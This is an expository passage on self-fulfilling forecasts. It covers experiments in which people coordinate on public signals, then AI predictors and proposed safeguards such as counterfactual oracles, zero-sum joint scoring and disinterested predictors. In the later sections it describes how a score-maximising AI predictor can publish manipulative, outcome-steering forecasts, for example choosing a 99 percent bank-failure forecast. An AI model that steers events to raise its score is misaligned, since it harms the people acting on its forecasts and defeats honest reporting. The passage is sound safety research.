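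The recommendations raised payoffs less than they could have. None of the differences between the recommendations was statistically significant, though with only four sessions of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The odds of 33, 67 and 0 percent, which in theory improve on any public signal, raised the average payoff by only 0.06 out of a possible 0.95. The recommendations never told both drivers to go straight, but both still did so in 14 percent of rounds, compared with 16 percent without recommendations. Telling exactly one driver to swerve raised the average payoff by 0.26 out of a possible 0.61. A mediator may therefore do better with a simple scheme than with one that is better in theory but relies on people remaining uncertain about each other.

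People also need a reason to pay attention to the signal. In *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, Arifovic and Jiang (2019) had participants play bank depositors who heard random public announcements predicting how many people would withdraw, then decided whether to withdraw themselves. Waiting paid more than withdrawing only if enough depositors waited, and the researchers varied the share required. Following the announcements was an equilibrium in every version, but participants responded strongly only when the required share was intermediate. Depositors have little reason to fear a predicted run if waiting pays more even when most people withdraw, and they get little reassurance from a prediction of calm if waiting pays more only when almost everyone waits.

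In Diamond's example of a bank, a patient depositor does better by waiting if at least about 44 of the 75 patient depositors wait, or 59 percent. That threshold is far from both 0 and 100 percent, so an announcement that the bank is calm could well affect what depositors do. Announcements could also do harm, because the same uncertainty would make depositors listen to an announcement of a run.

People sometimes follow a public signal to an outcome that is worse for all of them. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, studied an economy in which firms are more productive when other firms employ more people. It has three steady states, which differ in profitability, and a sunspot equilibrium that switches between the best and the worst. Some groups followed the signal, so they spent part of their time in the worst steady state. Other groups appeared to settle permanently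 in the best or the worst one.

As with bank runs, a rule against sunspots would have helped the groups that followed the announcements only if they had settled in the best steady state instead. These groups were probably more willing to follow the signal than participants given harmful recommendations in the game of chicken, because everyone heard the same announcement. Someone who expects all the other firms to cut back loses by expanding alone.

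People can ignore a signal when they have an alternative that is both better and safe. Fehr and colleagues cite an experiment by Julie Beugnot and others in which participants did not coordinate on the arbitrary signal, called a sunspot. The game had an equilibrium without a signal that paid the most and was the safest choice.

### Trust in the signal and in other people

People often disobey recommendations even when following them would benefit everyone. Cason and Sharma (2007) investigated why in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, using another version of chicken. Participants followed private recommendations about 80 percent of the time, and more often when they played against a robot that always obeyed. This held even when another person received the robot's earnings, so a wish to treat people differently from machines does not explain the result. The main obstacle was that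 participants were unsure what other people would do.

How much this doubt matters depends on what people could lose. In an example from Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, people meet in pairs and choose between two actions. The ambitious action pays 4 if the other person chooses it too and nothing otherwise. The cautious action pays 3 if the other person is ambitious and 2 if not. Everyone would be best off if all were ambitious, but how confident a person has to be depends on their attitude to risk:

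| Attitude to risk | Chooses the ambitious action if they expect this share of people to choose it |
|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | More than 2% |
| Risk-neutral | More than 67% |
| Risk-averse | More than 88% |

Suppose an announcement recommends the ambitious action and people expect 73 percent of others to obey, the highest rate in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment. A risk-neutral person would follow the announcement, but a risk-averse person would not.

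When only some people follow the signal, the outcome can be worse than if nobody does. If only the risk-seeking people choose the ambitious action and they make up 30 percent of the population, the average payoff is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone is cautious and 4 if everyone is ambitious. This division is stable because nobody gains by changing their action alone. Mohammadi and colleagues show that a planner can lead the population to the best outcome by making people more willing to take risks. The planner has to reach enough people and influence each of them enough, and a stronger effect on each person cannot make up for reaching too few.

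People may trust a signal more if it has been right before, but the evidence for this is mixed. Duffy and Feltovich found that participants followed recommendations slightly more often if doing so had worked well for them in earlier rounds. They estimated that a typical participant would follow about 65 percent of recommendations if obeying and disobeying had been equally successful, and about 72 percent if obeying had always been the right choice and disobeying always the wrong one.

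Training has had a clearer effect. Fehr and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which Ramon Marimon, Stephen Spear and Shyam Sunder first showed participants a signal that accompanied real changes in the economy. The participants learned to base their price forecasts on the signal and kept doing so after the real changes stopped. Most later experiments on sunspots also trained people to believe in the signal.

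The students in Berlin followed a public signal without any such training, so a record of accuracy is not always necessary. But their task was unusually easy, because the signal named a number they could choose and they lost nothing by following it as long as the other person did too. A good record probably matters more when following the signal is risky or its meaning is less obvious. The 1993 experiment also suggests a danger that people will keep following a once-informative signal after it has become arbitrary.

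## What accuracy leaves undecided for an AI predictor

A published forecast can coordinate people at least as well as the signals in these experiments. It names an outcome, so nobody has to guess what it means, and people have a reason to listen to a forecaster with a good record. A depositor who reads that a bank will probably fail may withdraw just because they know everyone else has read the same forecast and may act on it, even if they learn nothing about the bank's loans.

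*Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) discusses the few forecasters who have this much influence, using the investor Warren Buffett as the main example. Suppose Buffett buys a company's shares at $30 and the purchase pushes the price up to $33. Other investors still have reason to buy, because Buffett could have chosen many other companies and presumably expected a gain of more than 10 percent. Their purchases raise the price further, so Buffett's judgement comes true partly because people trusted it. If the company's earnings disappoint, the price eventually falls back. A bank failure allows no such correction, because once a forecast has caused a run and the bank has closed, nobody can observe whether the bank would have survived without the run.

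This makes it hard to judge an influential forecaster by results. Levmore argues that one can properly test a forecaster only on predictions that nobody hears or acts on, or on events that would have happened anyway. People usually don't test forecasters this way. As *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out, a streak of true predictions makes a predictor look good even if nobody can explain its success.

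### A bank with two accurate forecasts

Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this year, and everyone trusts it. If the published chance is below 40 percent, depositors leave their money in, and the bank has a 2 percent chance of failing because of bad loans. If the published chance is 40 percent or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 99 percent chance of failing.

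Two forecasts are self-fulfilling, 2 percent and 99 percent. Any other forecast is wrong. A forecast of 30 percent, for example, keeps depositors calm, so the true chance is 2 percent. The bank has the same loans and the same depositors in both cases, but nearly everyone is better off if the system publishes 2 percent. Requiring accuracy does not distinguish between the two forecasts. The three fundamentals-only rules don't either, for the same reasons as in Diamond's bank example.

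Developers need some measure of accuracy to train a forecasting system. A common one is the log score, which gives a forecast $p$ a loss of $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. If the true chance is $q$, the expected loss is

$$L(p,q) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

When the forecast has no effect on $q$, this loss is smallest at $p = q$, so an honest forecast scores best. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if, under this condition, an honest forecast always scores strictly better than any other. Developers also use the log score to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) mention in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

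In the bank example, however, the forecast does affect $q$:

| Published chance of failure | What depositors do | True chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stay | 2% | 0.098 |
| 10% | Stay | 2% | 0.149 |
| 39% | Stay | 2% | 0.503 |
| 50% | Run | 99% | 0.693 |
| 90% | Run | 99% | 0.127 |
| 99% | Run | 99% | 0.056 |

A system that chooses the forecast with the lowest expected loss will publish a 99 percent chance of failure rather than a 2 percent chance, and the bank will almost certainly fail. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling and perfectly accurate, so their expected losses differ only because the outcome is slightly less uncertain at 99 percent.

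The system does not select for failure itself. If rescuers saved 3 percent of banks after a run instead of 1 percent, the loss from publishing the self-fulfilling forecast of 97 percent would be 0.135, and the best-scoring forecast would be 2 percent. The bank's fate therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points in the rescue rate, which hardly matters to the depositors.

Another strictly proper score might favour the calm outcome, but no such score is neutral in general. An honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the true probability, so it can be the same at two probabilities but never at three. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between others never gets the highest expected score. If an event had self-fulfilling forecasts of 2, 50 and 99 percent, for example, no strictly proper score would favour 50.

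### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

A system that maximises its score need not give a truthful forecast of the outcome it brings about. It does so in the bank example only because depositors' behaviour changes in a single jump. Moving the forecast from 99 to 98 percent does not change what they do, so the system gains nothing by slightly misstating it.

Now suppose people respond gradually, so that each percentage point added to the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the true chance, and 80 percent is the only self-fulfilling forecast. The best-scoring forecast is then about 87 percent, although the true chance with that forecast is only 82 percent. The higher forecast scores better despite its small error because it makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

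To find the best forecast in general, write the true chance as a function $f(p)$ of the forecast and set the derivative of the expected loss to zero:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\;p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The left side is the error. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect ($f'(p) = 0$) or the forecast is exactly 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version of this result for any smooth, strictly proper score. If the response is a smooth function drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, there is zero probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent is self-fulfilling.

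They also showed that the error has an upper limit. With the log score and a yes-or-no event, the part of the formula after $f'(p)$ never exceeds about 0.22, so the error is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope of the response. If that slope is a quarter, the limit is 5.6 percentage points, and the error in the example above comes close to it. The limit is about twice as high for the quadratic score, which penalises the squared error.

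Their own example of a bank run shows how this dishonesty interacts with the choice of outcome. The true chance of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

which has self-fulfilling forecasts at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table adds the two forecasts at which the log loss is lowest on either side.

| Published chance of a run | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
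| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.252 |

An honest forecaster would score equally well by announcing a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of a run. One who cared only about the score would announce 97 percent, which would overstate the risk and also increase it.

The size of the problem in practice is unknown. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated about 950 random linear responses to forecasts of events with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. Real people's responses are not random linear functions, and a single forecast seldom has as much influence as in these simulations.

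For yes-or-no events, a different score can make the error as small as one likes, but only by penalising equal mistakes very unequally. Suppose the response has a slope of at most one half and the error must stay below 1 percentage point. Under their exponential score, a small mistake near 67 percent would be penalised over 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50 percent. They proved that every score with such a guarantee has this defect to some degree, and that with three or more outcomes no score can make the error arbitrarily small. The exponential score also still favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, so whoever designs it decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the bank survives.

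### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

The incentive to steer events disappears if training treats the outcome as given. After publishing a forecast $p$, the system moves its forecast towards the resulting chance $f(p)$ as if $f(p)$ were fixed, although a different forecast would have changed it. If the forecast settles, it settles at a self-fulfilling one, where $f(p) = p$. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system would probably be safer, because it is honest and does not select among self-fulfilling forecasts in pursuit of a goal.

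In the bank example, the starting point determines which accurate forecast the system reaches. If its first forecast is 35 percent, it observes a failure rate of 2 percent and moves down to that. If its first forecast is 45 percent, it observes a failure rate of 99 percent and moves up. A slightly pessimistic first guess is enough to cause the disaster, even though nothing in the training rewards it.

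Developers may start this process unintentionally by retraining a model on data that its earlier forecasts influenced. McCallum used the same kind of repeated revision to defend the minimal-state solution in Cagan's model, where revision always led to a single price level. In the example with the smooth response, revision moves a forecast of 50 percent down to 10 and a forecast of 70 percent up to 90. Forecasts on either side of 60 percent move away from it, so retraining rules out 60 percent but can still end at either 10 or 90 percent.

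Retraining may also fail to settle on a forecast. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall a case in which an event never happens if the forecast is above one half and always happens otherwise. Traffic jams might follow this pattern if drivers all avoided a road whenever a jam seemed likely. A system that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and is wrong every time. If it publishes the average of all past outcomes instead, its forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, and the swings shrink toward zero.

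Farina and Perdomo proved that this kind of calming effect is very general. Their theorem concerns "no-regret" learning methods, which ensure that, in the long run, the system's average loss is no higher than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Common methods such as gradient descent have this property under standard conditions. Suppose a system uses such a method for $T$ rounds and then answers each question with one of its $T$ past models, picked at random. The mixture is approximately stable, in the sense that no single model would have predicted the resulting data much better:

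$$\text{average loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{loss of the best single model on the same data} + \frac{\text{regret}}{T}.$$

This proof needs no assumptions about how people respond to forecasts, whereas earlier proofs required the forecasts' influence to be weak and smooth. It also extends to several forecasters who influence the same data. The random mixture matters because a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

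The theorem explains why retraining need not produce a runaway feedback loop, but a stable result can still be a bad one. Suppose a system forecasts the risk of failure for one bank after another, each like the bank above. It starts at 30 percent and then publishes the share of banks that have failed so far, which is a no-regret method for the squared error. Usually the first few banks survive and the forecast stays low. But if the first bank fails, the system publishes 100 percent for the second, whose depositors run. If the first bank survives and the second fails, the forecast rises to 50 percent, which also causes a run. Altogether, there is about a 4 percent chance that early failures lock the system into predicting, and causing, almost universal failure, and this outcome satisfies the theorem just as the low-forecast outcome does.

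### When people act against the forecast

Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. Levmore gives an example from private equity, in which investment firms buy stakes in companies that are not publicly traded. If Buffett warns that private equity is a poor investment, money leaves the industry. The remaining firms can then fund only their best ideas, so their average return rises and the warning looks mistaken.

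Suppose ten ventures would return 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 2 percent. If investors expect an average return of at least 12 percent, they fund all ten, which return 11 percent on average. If they expect less, they fund only the best five, which return 16 percent. No single forecast is right, because any forecast of 12 percent or more proves too high and any lower one proves too low. Levmore expects such errors to disappear with repetition, as investors and the forecaster learn to allow for each other's reactions, although politicians warning of rare disasters may never get enough practice. In this example, learning would help only if investors also stopped switching so abruptly between funding five ventures and funding ten.

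Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because of reactions like these. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered that an accurate forecast exists as long as people respond without sudden jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a learning system can always find accurate forecasts efficiently, however people respond, if it may randomize its forecasts.

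In the ventures example, the forecaster can be right on average by randomizing. Suppose it announces slightly less than 12 percent in one year out of five, chosen at random, and slightly more in the others. Returns are then 16 percent a fifth of the time and 11 percent otherwise, an average of 12. Nobody who treats 11.99 and 12.01 as the same number can detect a pattern in the errors, but the forecast is still wrong by 1 or 4 percentage points every year.

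Perdomo argues that accuracy of this kind can be worthless, using an event whose chance is always close to the forecast. The event is 1 percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and 1 point less likely if it is higher. The accurate policy is to switch at random between 50 percent and a number just above it. The event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25, practically the worst any forecast could achieve. If the forecaster always says 0 percent, the event happens 1 percent of the time and the error is 0.01. Always saying 100 percent gives the same error.

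The accurate forecasts are therefore "undesirable" in the sense that they make events hard to predict, which is little evidence about whether people are worse off. If the event is a bank failure, always forecasting 0 percent and always forecasting 100 percent have the same low error, but the first saves the bank and the second ruins it. The accurate policy lies between them, with half the banks failing. A system that minimised the error would have no reason to choose 0 percent over 100 percent, and a tiny change in the numbers would make it choose 100 percent.

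### How bad a self-fulfilling forecast could be

Researchers in AI safety have discussed this problem mainly for "oracle AI", a proposed system that answers questions and takes no other action. Its supporters hope it would be safer than a system that pursues goals in the world. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, moving prices so that either prediction comes true. The oracle therefore affects the world through whichever prediction it gives.

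The number of self-fulfilling sets of forecasts doubles with each separate bank like the one above. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets for ten banks and over a million for twenty. A system that maximised the log score would choose the set in which every bank fails.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) considers simpler systems that only predict the next item in a series. These too can end up aiming at self-confirming predictions if people see their output. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores similar worries about a fictional prediction machine. A machine can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without understanding that it influences anyone. As *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* explains, its operators might ask the same question repeatedly, with each new answer taking account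 of the reaction to the last. Once the answers stop changing, the operators have found a self-fulfilling forecast by accident.

It is less clear that ordinary training would favour the most predictable outcome. *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful predictor would search the self-fulfilling forecasts for the one with the best score. In its example, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that Alice will support Bob, they make peace. The system would choose whichever outcome is easier to predict.

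The author later withdrew this argument. If a model predicts the quarrel 70 percent of the time and the reconciliation 30 percent, the two then happen at those rates, so the model already matches its data and training does not favour either. The correction is convincing for a system that learns to match what it observes. It does not apply to one that learns which forecasts score best, where the result of Oesterheld and colleagues holds. Even the first kind of system would keep causing the quarrel 70 percent of the time.

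Past data cannot show whether developers have built a model that ignores its influence on outcomes or one that exploits it. Rubi and Johannes note that when a model learns from historical records, none of the outcomes depended on its own forecasts. Both kinds of model would therefore fit the records equally well, and they would differ only after people began to act on their published forecasts.

The most alarming version of the worry concerns outcomes that nobody has thought of. *Predicting perverse donors* argues that although a predictor cannot act directly, its predictions could lead people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. Whether it would make such predictions depends on how self-confirming they are compared with mundane ones, which is very hard to estimate, and on whether the predictor can find them.

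The laboratory experiments suggest that this power has limits. People mostly ignored harmful private recommendations, but public signals led some groups into a bad outcome, and a trusted public forecast is more like those signals. Such a forecast can lead people only to outcomes that their own reactions would sustain, but these include bank runs.

Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that when several answers would each come true if announced, an oracle that picks one of them is acting as an agent, even if it was only supposed to report. Heitzig does not object to influence itself, since people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. Telling the oracle to pick the best answer for humanity does not solve the problem. As Rubi and Johannes point out, the developers would then have to specify what is good for people, which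 they had hoped to avoid by building a system that only makes predictions.

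## Rules for an AI predictor and the outcomes each one gives up

Accuracy does not determine whether an AI system should publish the 2 percent or the 99 percent forecast for the bank, so the system's developers need another rule. The rules researchers have proposed differ in who chooses, and each can lose a good outcome.

### Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast

A predictor gains nothing by steering people if its reward depends only on forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, based their "counterfactual oracle" on this idea. Whenever someone asks it a question, a random device may, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the device does not hide the answer, people read it and the oracle's reward is zero.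 Let $F$ be the quantity people ask about, $o$ the oracle's answer and $S$ a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is

$$\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\left[S(F,o)\mid \text{nobody reads } o\right],$$

so the oracle does best by reporting what $F$ would be on average if nobody read the answer. The incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts vanishes, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, because nothing that happens after people read an answer affects the reward.

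In the bank example, depositors run if the published chance of failure is 40 percent or more. The counterfactual oracle's effect on the bank depends on how likely the bank was to fail without a forecast.

| Chance of failure if nobody reads the forecast | Published forecast | What depositors do | Chance of failure after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Stay | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | Stay | 2% |
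| 50% | 50% | Run | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | Run | 99% |

If depositors would have stayed calm anyway, the rule yields the good outcome. If there is about an even chance that they would panic on their own, the oracle publishes 50 percent and starts the run. Silence would have been better for the bank, and a forecast of 2 percent would have been better still and would have come true. In the last row, depositors are already panicking, and the oracle confirms the panic even though a trusted forecast of 2 percent could have ended it.

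The counterfactual oracle's predictions can depend on habit, rumour and convention as well as fundamentals, because these can affect what people do without a forecast. If someone asks what banknotes will buy next year, it will predict that they keep their value, since people already expect that, whereas the no-bubble rule would require a prediction that they will be worthless. The counterfactual oracle therefore tends to preserve good conventions that people already follow, but it cannot help them reach new ones. In Slobodyan's poverty trap, for example, it would predict that people stay poor.

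Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A company's actual profit was 70 percent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 percent of the published forecast. The network's errors fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the ideal oracle predicts 6 and the company earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been fully self-fulfilling, so the rule gives up accuracy and 2.7 units of profit.

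Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it knows that its premise is false. But people sometimes want to know what would happen if they did nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning about a future risk should be self-negating, since people ask for it to prevent the harm. A warning about a bank can backfire, because it may lead depositors to withdraw their money as well as leading a regulator to strengthen the bank.

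The design also requires questions that a machine can grade after hiding the answer. For example, the oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment without seeing the prediction. People must not ask a second oracle when the device hides the first one's answer, because the first oracle could then be predicting their reaction to the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if each answer has a 1 percent chance of being hidden, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

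Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a design that lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of approved ones. This would not save the bank if the list contained both 2 and 99 percent, because an oracle rewarded by the log score would still choose 99. They warn that this design is least suitable for questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

### Making predictors compete

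Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, which describe what would happen under each available action. A lone forecaster may have a reason to lie about these. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm in which action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. The decision-maker wants success, and the forecaster wants a low log loss on the action taken. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.693. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected loss is only 0.562 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

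Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and give each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, the scores are

$$S_1 = s(p_1) - s(p_2), \qquad S_2 = s(p_2) - s(p_1),$$

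where $s(p_i)$ is the ordinary score of predictor $i$'s forecast for the chosen action. An action with an easily predictable result raises both ordinary scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it.

Suppose the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, and both predictors are honest about B.

| Predicted success of A (predictor 1, predictor 2) | Action chosen | Expected score of predictor 1 | Expected score of predictor 2 |
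|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 50% | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 20%, 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors give false forecasts for A, either can gain 0.22 by switching to an honest one, so this is not an equilibrium. They cannot sustain an exaggerated forecast for B either, because one could win with an honest forecast while the other's exaggeration kept B attractive.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this game, the decision-maker takes the action they most prefer and receives honest forecasts of its results. Hudson also proved that only zero-sum scoring achieves this if the rules treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, so ordinary rivalry between forecasting companies is unlikely to produce the same honesty. Forecasts for the other actions may be less reliable, although the decision-maker can improve them by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable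 actions.

The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that the list of actions is detailed enough. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, for example, a forecast can still influence which meal they order. A long list is manageable because the decision-maker can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining actions with the other, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 actions.

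Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting models benefit during training from influencing the decision. Models trained with ordinary scores became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the decision-maker's gains both kept improving. Zero-sum training also corrected models that had already learned to manipulate, and if the two competing forecasts differed, it did so faster and more thoroughly than just removing the incentive. The competing forecasts came from copies of a single model, so the experiment is only weak evidence about rivals with different information.

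A more basic limitation is that the theorem needs a decision-maker who chooses the action, and there is none when depositors read a forecast and react separately. Suppose two predictors with zero-sum log scores each publish a chance that the bank will fail, and depositors react to the average. If both publish 2 percent, either one can switch to 99, which raises the average to 50.5 and causes the run. It then outscores its rival by a wide margin, because the rival gave failure only a 2 percent chance. The only equilibrium is for both to publish 99 percent. If depositors instead believe the lower forecast, the only equilibrium is for both to publish 2 percent. Such competition can therefore make the run inevitable or impossible, depending on how depositors combine the forecasts.

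Joint scoring better suits a regulator who is deciding whether to guarantee deposits and wants to know the chance of failure with and without a guarantee. In that case, it excludes no outcome the regulator can bring about, but the choice depends on the regulator's preferences.

### Choosing the forecast with the best consequences

A predictor could avoid losing good outcomes by publishing whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the best outcome. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, studied how to combine forecasting with steering outcomes in this way. In one of their examples, a school district uses forecasts to find and help students who are likely to drop out. If the help works, those students graduate and the forecasts look wrong, even though they served their purpose.

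Kim and Perdomo propose training a model to estimate how likely an outcome would be after each possible forecast, without fixing a goal in advance. Let $\tilde p(x,\hat y)$ be the estimated chance of the outcome in case $x$ after forecast $\hat y$. A user then chooses a loss function $\ell$, which measures how bad a result is, and publishes the forecast that minimizes

$$\tilde p(x,\hat y)\,\ell(x,\hat y,1) + \bigl(1-\tilde p(x,\hat y)\bigr)\,\ell(x,\hat y,0).$$

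The numbers 1 and 0 stand for whether the outcome happens. They proved that a single, fairly simple model can serve every goal on a given list, even if the goals conflict and people's true responses are extremely complicated. For each goal, its decisions are nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen comparison set. The goal makes all the difference in the bank example:

| Goal | Published chance of failure | Actual chance of failure |
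|---|---|---|
| Lowest log loss | 99% | 99% |
| Fewest failures | Anything below 40% | 2% |
| Fewest failures, with self-fulfilling forecasts only | 2% | 2% |

A predictor designed only to prevent bank failures has no incentive to be honest unless it is restricted to self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose another bank's loans are so bad that it would have a 60 percent chance of failing even if every depositor stayed. Any forecast of 40 percent or more causes a run, so the only self-fulfilling forecast is 99 percent. Without the restriction, the predictor would publish 39 percent, which would keep the bank open for now but also persuade people to leave their savings in a bank that will probably fail. With the restriction, the predictor cannot mislead people in this way, but it also cannot prevent the run.

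Learning how people respond is another obstacle. Kim and Perdomo's training method uses data from an experiment that randomly assigns decisions. A school district might reasonably choose at random which students get extra help. But if an experimenter published random forecasts between 0 and 100 percent about banks like the one in the example, 60 percent of the forecasts would cause a run. The method also assumes that a forecast about one case affects only that case, but news about one bank can frighten another bank's depositors.

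Kim and Perdomo's model can be trained without a goal, because the user supplies one afterward. Developers could instead train a predictor to bring about good outcomes, but that would reward it for influencing events. Such a system could learn to publish false but reassuring forecasts or to discourage people from consulting other forecasters. Restricting it to self-fulfilling forecasts would help only if someone could check that each forecast was self-fulfilling.

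Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose leaving the choice to software separate from the predictor. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. It can still estimate what would happen if someone published a given forecast. The software uses these estimates to look for self-fulfilling forecasts. If it finds several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. If it finds none, it can choose the forecast that comes closest to being self-fulfilling.

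This software also withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with publishing nothing. Suppose the bank would have a 2 percent chance of failure without a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 99 percent would change the odds of failure from 1:49 to 99:1, so the software would withhold it. If depositors were going to run anyway, publishing 99 percent would not change the odds, so it would pass this test. The criterion of lowest predicted harm would still favour 2 percent.

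The proposal is a design with a conditional safety argument, not yet a working system. Bengio and colleagues leave it to people to define harm, which they acknowledge is very difficult. A narrow definition can discard good outcomes. In the earlier example of paper money that might fail in any generation, people were better off accepting the risk than living without money. If the software had to minimize the chance of anyone losing their savings, it would forecast that money will be worthless, and people would then never accept money.

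There may be no definition of "socially better" that treats everyone neutrally. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe social welfare as a weighted average of what individuals gain, with weights a planner must choose. They argue that even maximizing accuracy involves a choice of weights, because it treats a correct prediction as equally valuable to everyone. Suppose one self-fulfilling forecast gives farmers 6 and weavers 2, and another gives farmers 3 and weavers 4. With equal weights the first is better, by 8 to 7, but if weavers count double, the second is better, by 11 to 10. Whoever sets the weights in a widely trusted predictor therefore decides which group gains more.

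Developers could limit this power by letting the predictor choose a forecast only if its outcome Pareto dominates the others, since the weights would then make no difference. But hardly any real outcome would qualify, because even a bank's survival hurts investors who have bet against it.

### Giving people a list

A predictor could instead report all the self-fulfilling forecasts and let someone with legal responsibility, such as a bank regulator, choose among them. That person would then have to justify the choice. But the list is also a public statement, and people may react to it.

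If depositors learn that the bank's chance of failure is either 2 percent or 99 percent and consider the two equally likely, they will estimate it at 50.5 percent and run. They stay only if they think the 99 percent case is less than about 39 percent likely. Giving the list to an official in confidence can avoid this problem, but a leak could start the run, and secrecy makes it harder for the public to hold the official accountable.

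Heitzig's startup example shows the same problem. If an oracle announces a 10, 80 or 90 percent chance of success, that forecast comes true, because the founder and investors adjust their effort and money to it. If it announces the whole range from 10 to 90 percent, the uncertainty unsettles the founder, and the chance of success becomes about 41 percent. That result lies within the range but is not one of the self-fulfilling forecasts.

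Readers may narrow a reported set down and act on any part of it. Heitzig therefore requires that the set contain exactly the outcomes that could result if they did, not just the result of announcing the whole set. Several sets may meet this condition, and Heitzig's default is the smallest. To find it, the oracle starts with the chance of success if it gave no answer, which here is 40 percent. It adds the chance of success if it announced 40 percent, which is 31 percent, and continues this way until the set stops growing.

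This procedure leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but its result depends on the starting point. Starting from 40 percent, the values fall towards 10, and the set never includes 80 or 90. The founder would not learn that a confident forecast could also have come true. Heitzig describes an alternative that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but in this example it gives the range from 10 to 90 percent, which is much less informative and leads to the mediocre 41. Developers still have to choose which version to use.

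Long lists are also a problem, since twenty such banks have over a million combinations. An official can consider the banks one at a time unless they affect one another. In that case, someone has to choose which few combinations the official sees, and that person has much of the power the list was meant to give the official.

### What can be wrong with a good self-fulfilling forecast

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that a self-fulfilling forecast can be a problem even if its outcome is good, because it hides mistakes. When a forecast comes true, nobody has an obvious reason to ask whether it had any basis or who was responsible for the result.

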